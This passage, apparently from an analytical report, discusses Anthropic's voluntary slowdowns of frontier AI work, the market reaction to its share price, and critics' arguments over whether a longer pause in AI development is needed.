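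Anthropic had already slowed some of its own work. It said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model on research to make future models more capable, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called these steps experiments, so the company can drop them. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, as Parekh pointed out in an earlier post on the essay. Anthropic presumably did not want to wait three months while its rivals carried on.

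Investors did not seem to expect the rules to be ruinous. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone public that month at $83 a share, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cited. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though. Investors may have thought the rules were affordable, or agreed with Sacks that they would hurt Anthropic's competitors more.

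Some critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. In his essay, Amodei had rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Trump gives a similar reason for resisting rules altogether.
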